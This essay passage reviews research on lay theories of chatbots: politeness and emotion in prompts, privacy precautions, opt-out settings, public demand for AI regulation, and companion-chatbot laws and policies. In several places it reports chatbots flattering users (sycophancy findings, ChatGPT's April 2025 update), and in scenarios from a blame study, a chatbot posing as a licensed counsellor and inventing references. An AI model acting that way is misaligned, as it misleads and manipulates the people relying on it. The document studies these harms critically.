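Some people try to get better answers by treating the chatbot as a person who responds to kindness, pressure or money. Tests of politeness have given conflicting results. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) rewrote 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones and gave them to GPT-4o. It got 80.8 percent right when the wording was very polite and 84.8 percent when it was very rude, a difference of only two questions in 50.

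In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked three models 1,446 questions in different tones, running each version ten times. The polite version began "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and the rude one called the model a "poor creature". Rudeness lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout on some humanities subjects, but hardly affected Gemini 2.0 Flash. When the researchers combined the subjects, most of the differences were no longer statistically significant.

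Both results could arise if tone helps on some questions and hurts on others, because a small test may happen to include more questions of one kind. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found this mixed effect for politeness in *Prompting Science Report 1*. Kumar (2026), in *No Universal Courtesy*, compared responses in three languages and found that politeness improved their average quality by up to 11 percent, but not consistently across languages or models.

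Emotional appeals have similarly weak effects. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a sentence expressing happiness, fear, anger or another emotion before questions from six standard tests. Accuracy usually changed very little, and saying "extremely afraid" instead of "afraid" made little further difference. The researchers got more reliable gains by training a program to choose an emotion for each question, so the wording has some effect, but users have no practical way to make that choice themselves.

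Patel and Liang (2026), in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*, found that positive emotional wording made answers more accurate but also more sycophantic. This gives some support to the Reddit users who write in a colder tone to discourage flattery.

A polite phrase, a threat or an offer of money adds text to the context window, which can slightly change which words are likely to come next, so a model doesn't need feelings for any of these effects to occur. If a model responded to money as a worker does, larger offers should produce better answers. Researchers can test this by varying the amount. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) used offers from $1 to $1,000, as well as a statement that the user wouldn't tip. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tests offers of pay both with and without asking the model to imitate a human, which can help separate the effect of the offer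 from that of playing a person who wants money.

### Which precautions work, and why

A precaution that fails for one purpose can still work for another. For example, deleting a chat at least hides it from anyone who later opens the account.

| Precaution | What people may suppose | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| **Works for the expected reason** | | |
| Leaving out a bank account number | The company can't store what it never receives | Keeps the number out of the chat |
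| Asking a neutral question | The chatbot can't tell which answer I want | Removes the hint, unless memory supplies it |
| **Can work for another reason** | | |
| Asking for honest criticism | It will stop hiding its real opinion | Makes objections more likely, deserved or not |
| Asking a second chatbot | If both agree, the answer is right | May reveal a disagreement worth checking |
| **Mostly reassures** | | |
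| Deleting a chat after training | The model will forget it | Removes the stored chat but leaves the model unchanged |
| Paraphrasing a revealing remark | Different words will hide me | Often leaves the clue in place |
| Being polite to get accurate answers | It will try harder for me | Has small effects that users can't predict |

### When the settings are the problem

Even someone with an accurate theory can find it hard to use the right setting. When Zhang and colleagues interviewed ChatGPT users in 2023, users who opted out of training in the settings also lost their chat history. A separate form let people opt out and keep their history, but OpenAI had put the link in a help article. Some participants allowed training because they wanted to keep their history, a sensible choice between the two options they could see.

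ChatGPT users no longer have to make that trade-off, but few who have opted out would guess that giving a response a thumbs-up can still make the whole conversation available for training.

An unfamiliar control can even deter people from using a chatbot. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026), people were less willing to use a chatbot for emotional conversations if it offered a training opt-out than if it offered deletion. Some had trouble understanding the opt-out, and only 14 percent of those who saw it had used one in such conversations before. Companies that want people to use the opt-out therefore have to explain it.

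The wording of the explanation matters too. One student in the panel trial said she would opt out of training, but decided to keep sharing her chats after reading a description like the one in ChatGPT. She may have learned something that changed her mind, or the description may have made sharing sound more attractive.

Some of the people Malki and colleagues surveyed suggested better controls, including scheduled automatic deletion and a way to change the training setting during a conversation. Being able to change the setting partway through would suit someone who starts by asking for a recipe and later mentions a diagnosis.

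## Do lay theories shape what people want from governments?

Users can ask governments to make companies redesign a chatbot's settings, and most Americans want more regulation of AI. In the Searchlight survey of August 2025, 67 percent were more worried that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 65 percent of 1,330 adults surveyed in February and March thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8 percent thought it had done too much. Annenberg's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the share answering "too little" at 68 percent in June and July, a rise small enough to be chance.

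People in other countries also want regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including China, India and Brazil, and found strong average support in all of them. When respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals, those meant to protect people's safety won 12 percentage points more often than those meant to promote innovation.

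These questions were about AI in general, so respondents who wanted more regulation may not have been thinking of chatbots. In the summer Annenberg survey, 69 percent expected AI to harm personal privacy and data security over the next ten years, 61 percent expected harm to children's safety online, and 58 percent expected harm to employment. Opposition to new data centres nearby had risen from 49 to 61 percent in four months.

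### Do beliefs about chatbots predict these demands?

No published study seems to have tested whether people who think that a chatbot looks up its answers, or that its makers built it to keep users talking, want different laws from people who don't.

The Searchlight figures show that people don't need the right theory to want regulation. Only 28 percent of respondents knew how a chatbot produces its answers, but 67 percent feared too little regulation. So at least 39 percent of the sample had the mechanism wrong and still feared too little regulation, which is more than half of everyone who got the question wrong. The totals don't show whether people who got it right were more or less worried, but researchers could check this in the full dataset, which the institute has released. They could also use the National AI Opinion Monitor, which has tracked both how Americans understand AI and what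 they think about regulating it since 2024, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026).

Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who knew more about AI were more supportive of regulation. But they measured knowledge with three factual questions, whose answers were face recognition, Anthropic and deepfakes. Someone could get all three right from reading the news and still believe that ChatGPT has a database of answers.

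*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct test, with four experiments. US adults read about an invented office assistant called Corion. The descriptions differed in whether Corion could set its own goals and act independently (autonomy) or have sensations and moods (sentience). Participants then rated how harmful AI in general might be and said whether they supported bans on several kinds of advanced AI.

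| Participants | What the description varied | Effect on perceived harm | Effect on support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 254 | Autonomy | Autonomy raised it | No clear effect |
| 256 | Sentience | Sentience raised it | Sentience raised it |
| 741 | Both | Autonomy raised it | Sentience lowered it |
| 1,451 | Both | Autonomy raised it | No clear effect |

The descriptions changed what people believed about Corion. In the first experiment, people who read the autonomous version rated its autonomy at 75 out of 100 on average, compared with 12 among those who read the other version. They also rated AI as more harmful, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. But they did not support bans more, and neither did people who read about an autonomous Corion in the later experiments. The effect of sentience on support for bans reversed between the second and third experiments and disappeared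 in the largest one.

Pauketat and colleagues suggest that beliefs about one AI's abilities may have little effect on policy preferences. That seems a fair reading, but the experiments asked about bans on advanced AI, which are very different from rules for a chatbot people already use. Someone who learned that Corion had moods might want it labelled or kept away from children without wanting anything banned.

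Surveys about sentience don't answer this question either. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), 59 percent of the public agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without, and 66 percent wanted immediate regulation. Bans were less popular, with 31 percent in favour and 41 percent against. These are opinions about what governments should do if such systems exist, so they don't show whether people who think ChatGPT is conscious want stricter laws than people who don't.

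Research on metaphors is at a similar stage. *From tools to thieves* (2025) collects the metaphors Americans use for AI and suggests that people who fear being replaced may favour restrictions. That is a reasonable guess, but fear of replacement could produce both the metaphor and the wish for restrictions.

### Risk, companies, jobs and party

Perceived risk predicts support for regulation much better than any belief about how AI works that researchers have measured. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of about 1,100 US adults. Among otherwise similar people, each standard deviation of perceived risk went with 0.49 standard deviations more support for slowing AI development and 0.59 more for banning advanced AI. The result is a little circular, because one risk question was whether AI is likely to cause human extinction,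 and anyone who thinks so has an obvious reason to want a ban.

It is less clear that distrust of companies matters. In the same analysis, people who trusted AI companies more were somewhat less keen to slow AI down, but no less keen on bans once Bullock and colleagues accounted for perceived risk. Lundgren and Tallberg found no link between trust in technology firms and support for regulation, but they asked only whether AI requires regulation, and people can trust a company and still want it to have rules.

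Many Americans have a theory about what AI companies want. In a poll by CBS News (2026), 78 percent thought AI companies were encouraging the use of AI to replace human workers, and the same share thought they were doing so to gain more power. Most also thought the companies were trying to advance science and medicine (71 percent) and make people's tasks easier (68 percent). Annenberg found in the spring that 41 percent of employed people were worried about losing work or hours to AI.

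Party makes a large difference in the United States. In the summer Annenberg survey, 80 percent of Democrats but 58 percent of Republicans said the government had done too little. The gap between people who hadn't used AI in the past month (71 percent) and heavy users (63 percent) was smaller and could be due to chance. Lundgren and Tallberg, however, found no effect of left-right ideology across their seven countries. The wording may explain the conflict, because a question about whether the government has done too little prompts people to judge the current president, unlike a question about whether AI requires regulation.

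All this makes it hard to learn much from a simple correlation. Someone who distrusts AI companies may believe that ChatGPT's flattery is a trick to keep people hooked and may also want stricter laws, even if the belief isn't why they want them. To test whether such beliefs affect what people want, researchers could tell one random group that a chatbot flatters people because the company wanted longer conversations, tell another that the flattery was a side effect of training on users' ratings, and then ask both which rules they would support.

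### Who gets the blame

Theories about chatbots are more clearly connected to blame. *The Siren Song of LLMs* describes interviews with 34 people under 30, who read 11 short scenarios. Each scenario came with two replies, one manipulative and one neutral. If participants saw manipulation, they said who was responsible for it.

When a chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor, 22 people blamed the company, eight the model and two the user. When it invented academic references, 13 blamed the model, 11 the company and two the user. Six blamed the user for being taken in by flattery, and one participant said that users "just blindly trust" the chatbot. People who thought the company had intended the behaviour tended to blame the company, while those who thought language models simply behave that way tended to blame the model. Some thought that a disclaimer partly excused the company.

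The researchers conclude that people's explanations shape whom they hold responsible. People might also decide whom to blame first and then find an explanation to match. The same people answered every scenario, and the number blaming the company fell from 22 to 11, so blame depends heavily on what the chatbot did. The scenarios were hypothetical, and nobody asked the participants which laws they wanted.

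Still, someone who blames the model could easily ask too little of the company, which, unlike the model, a court can fine for invented references. Developers choose the tests and rewards that can encourage a model to guess, so they have more influence over these errors than 13 of these participants thought.

### Companion laws in New York and California

Legislators also need some theory of why chatbots cause harm, and the first American laws on companion chatbots reflect several. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires companies to remind users that they are not talking to a human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires a notice that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might think it is. Every three hours, companies must also remind users they know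 are minors to take a break.

The notices make most sense if people come to harm because they forget, or never knew, that the chatbot is a machine. Some people probably do, particularly children, but most adults already know, and few believe that today's AI is sentient. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, a banner identifying the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect on people discussing a real conflict. The experiment tested adults in a single conversation, so it doesn't rule out an effect on a teenager who has talked to the same character for months. But if the legislators were wrong about the cause of harm, a notice that tells people what they already know will do little. The break reminder is more likely to help, because it interrupts the conversation whatever the user believes.

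Both laws also require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to crisis services. How well the procedure works depends on whether the software detects those thoughts. The requirement doesn't rely on any theory of why a conversation went wrong. Whether the model agreed with the user because of its training or its behaviour drifted over a long exchange, the company has to recognise the danger and respond.

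New York's legal definition of an AI companion implies a theory of what makes people attached to chatbots. It covers systems that simulate a lasting relationship by remembering past conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A company could argue that a chatbot that waits for users to bring up their feelings falls outside the law, even if people become just as attached to it.

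An early version of the California bill would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop a companion from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as a slot machine does, or from encouraging more use. Legislators removed this requirement before the bill passed. The theory that companions work like slot machines doesn't match the training methods that companion companies have published. Chai and Meta trained models to predict which replies would keep people writing, which doesn't require unpredictable rewards. The broader wording about encouraging use would have fitted those methods better.

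Even the broader wording might not have covered the flattery in ChatGPT's April 2025 update, because a company that rewards answers users like could fairly say that it isn't rewarding engagement. A rule requiring companies to test for flattery before release would have applied whether the flattery came from rewarding engagement, from rewarding approval or by accident.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

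In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. The companies included Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the company behind Character.AI. The commission asked how they make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for harm to children before and after release.

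The commission said it was concerned that chatbots imitate human feelings and intentions, which may lead children and teenagers to trust them as friends. The question about money adds a second possible cause, that companies profit from the attachment. There is good evidence that companies train some companion apps, including Meta's characters, for engagement, but the evidence for ChatGPT is weaker.

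An inquiry based on a mistaken theory can be more useful than a ban based on one. The commission might learn from the companies' answers that engagement targets had little to do with the harm, and it would still have their answers about testing. It can also demand internal records that no outside researcher could get.

### The order on political neutrality

Under President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, the language models that federal agencies buy should be truthful and politically neutral. Neutrality means that developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

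This treats political slant as something a developer puts in on purpose. That does happen, as with Grok, but a model can also pick up a slant that nobody planned. The order's main example is a mix of the two. It describes an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in images, which Google's Gemini had done in 2024. Google had deliberately tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but said it had failed to allow for requests where that made no sense.

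If most slant is unintended, a developer could obey the ban and still sell the government a slanted model. The two principles might also conflict, because the reward models that Fulay, Brannon and colleagues trained only to prefer true statements still leaned left. A company that corrected this lean to comply with the rule against building in political judgements would be deliberately making a political adjustment.

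The order could still reduce slant if companies respond by telling their models to be neutral, since Americans rated answers as more neutral when Westwood, Grimmer and Hall gave models that instruction. Companies can also comply by disclosing things like system prompts or test results. A published prompt helps only if the slant comes from the prompt and the published version is complete, which Grok's wasn't. Test results are more useful because they can reveal a slant whatever its cause.

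### Publishers' policies

Academic publishers also write rules about AI, and Lin compares the wording that three of them used in April 2026 with common misconceptions. SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science stated that AI tools are "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". Lin objects that this treats such thinking as something a system either has completely or lacks, and would instead ask how reliably a tool performs a particular task. AlphaEvolve's new mathematical results are hard to reconcile with the publishers' statement.

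Other examples are less convincing. The Association for Psychological Science warned that language models can produce text that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible". Lin thinks this encourages people to see the models only as text generators and to ignore the search and checking tools used with them. But the warning is true as written, and an author who follows it will check the science.

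The American Psychological Association warned that the organisation running an AI tool will probably have access to whatever people enter. Lin objects that this treats the context window, company logs and other kinds of storage as the same thing, though they have different rules. A reviewer deciding whether to paste a confidential manuscript into ChatGPT doesn't need those distinctions, because OpenAI receives the text regardless. The distinctions matter more to a publisher deciding which tools to allow, since a model that runs on the reviewer's own computer needn't send the manuscript to anyone.

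Lin's comparison shows that experts can write policies that fit a folk theory. But it relies on short quotations, so it can't show that the experts believed the theory or that the policies led anyone to a bad decision.

### Right about the harm, wrong about the cause

Voters can know that a machine is hurting people without understanding how it works. Someone whose brakes fail can reasonably demand safer cars without knowing why the brakes failed. Similarly, people noticed ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 before OpenAI had explained it, and Claude users who suspected secret cost-cutting that August were right that their answers had got worse. In both cases, only the company had the data to find the cause.

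This is a good defence of the 67 percent who fear too little regulation, because they are asking for more oversight and very few of them propose a particular change to how chatbots work. It is also a reason to write rules about results where possible, such as one requiring a company to show how often its chatbot endorses a plan to stop taking prescribed medication. Such a rule can work even if the legislators' theory is wrong, as long as someone can measure the result.

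The defence is weaker when people ask for a specific remedy. Many of the people Malki and colleagues surveyed believed that deleting a chat also makes the model forget it. Voters who believe this might be satisfied with a law that guaranteed a delete button. They would be right to worry about what the model had learned, but the law would remove only the stored chats. Preventing the model from learning from their chats would require limits set before training, and voters who think deletion is enough have no reason to ask for those.
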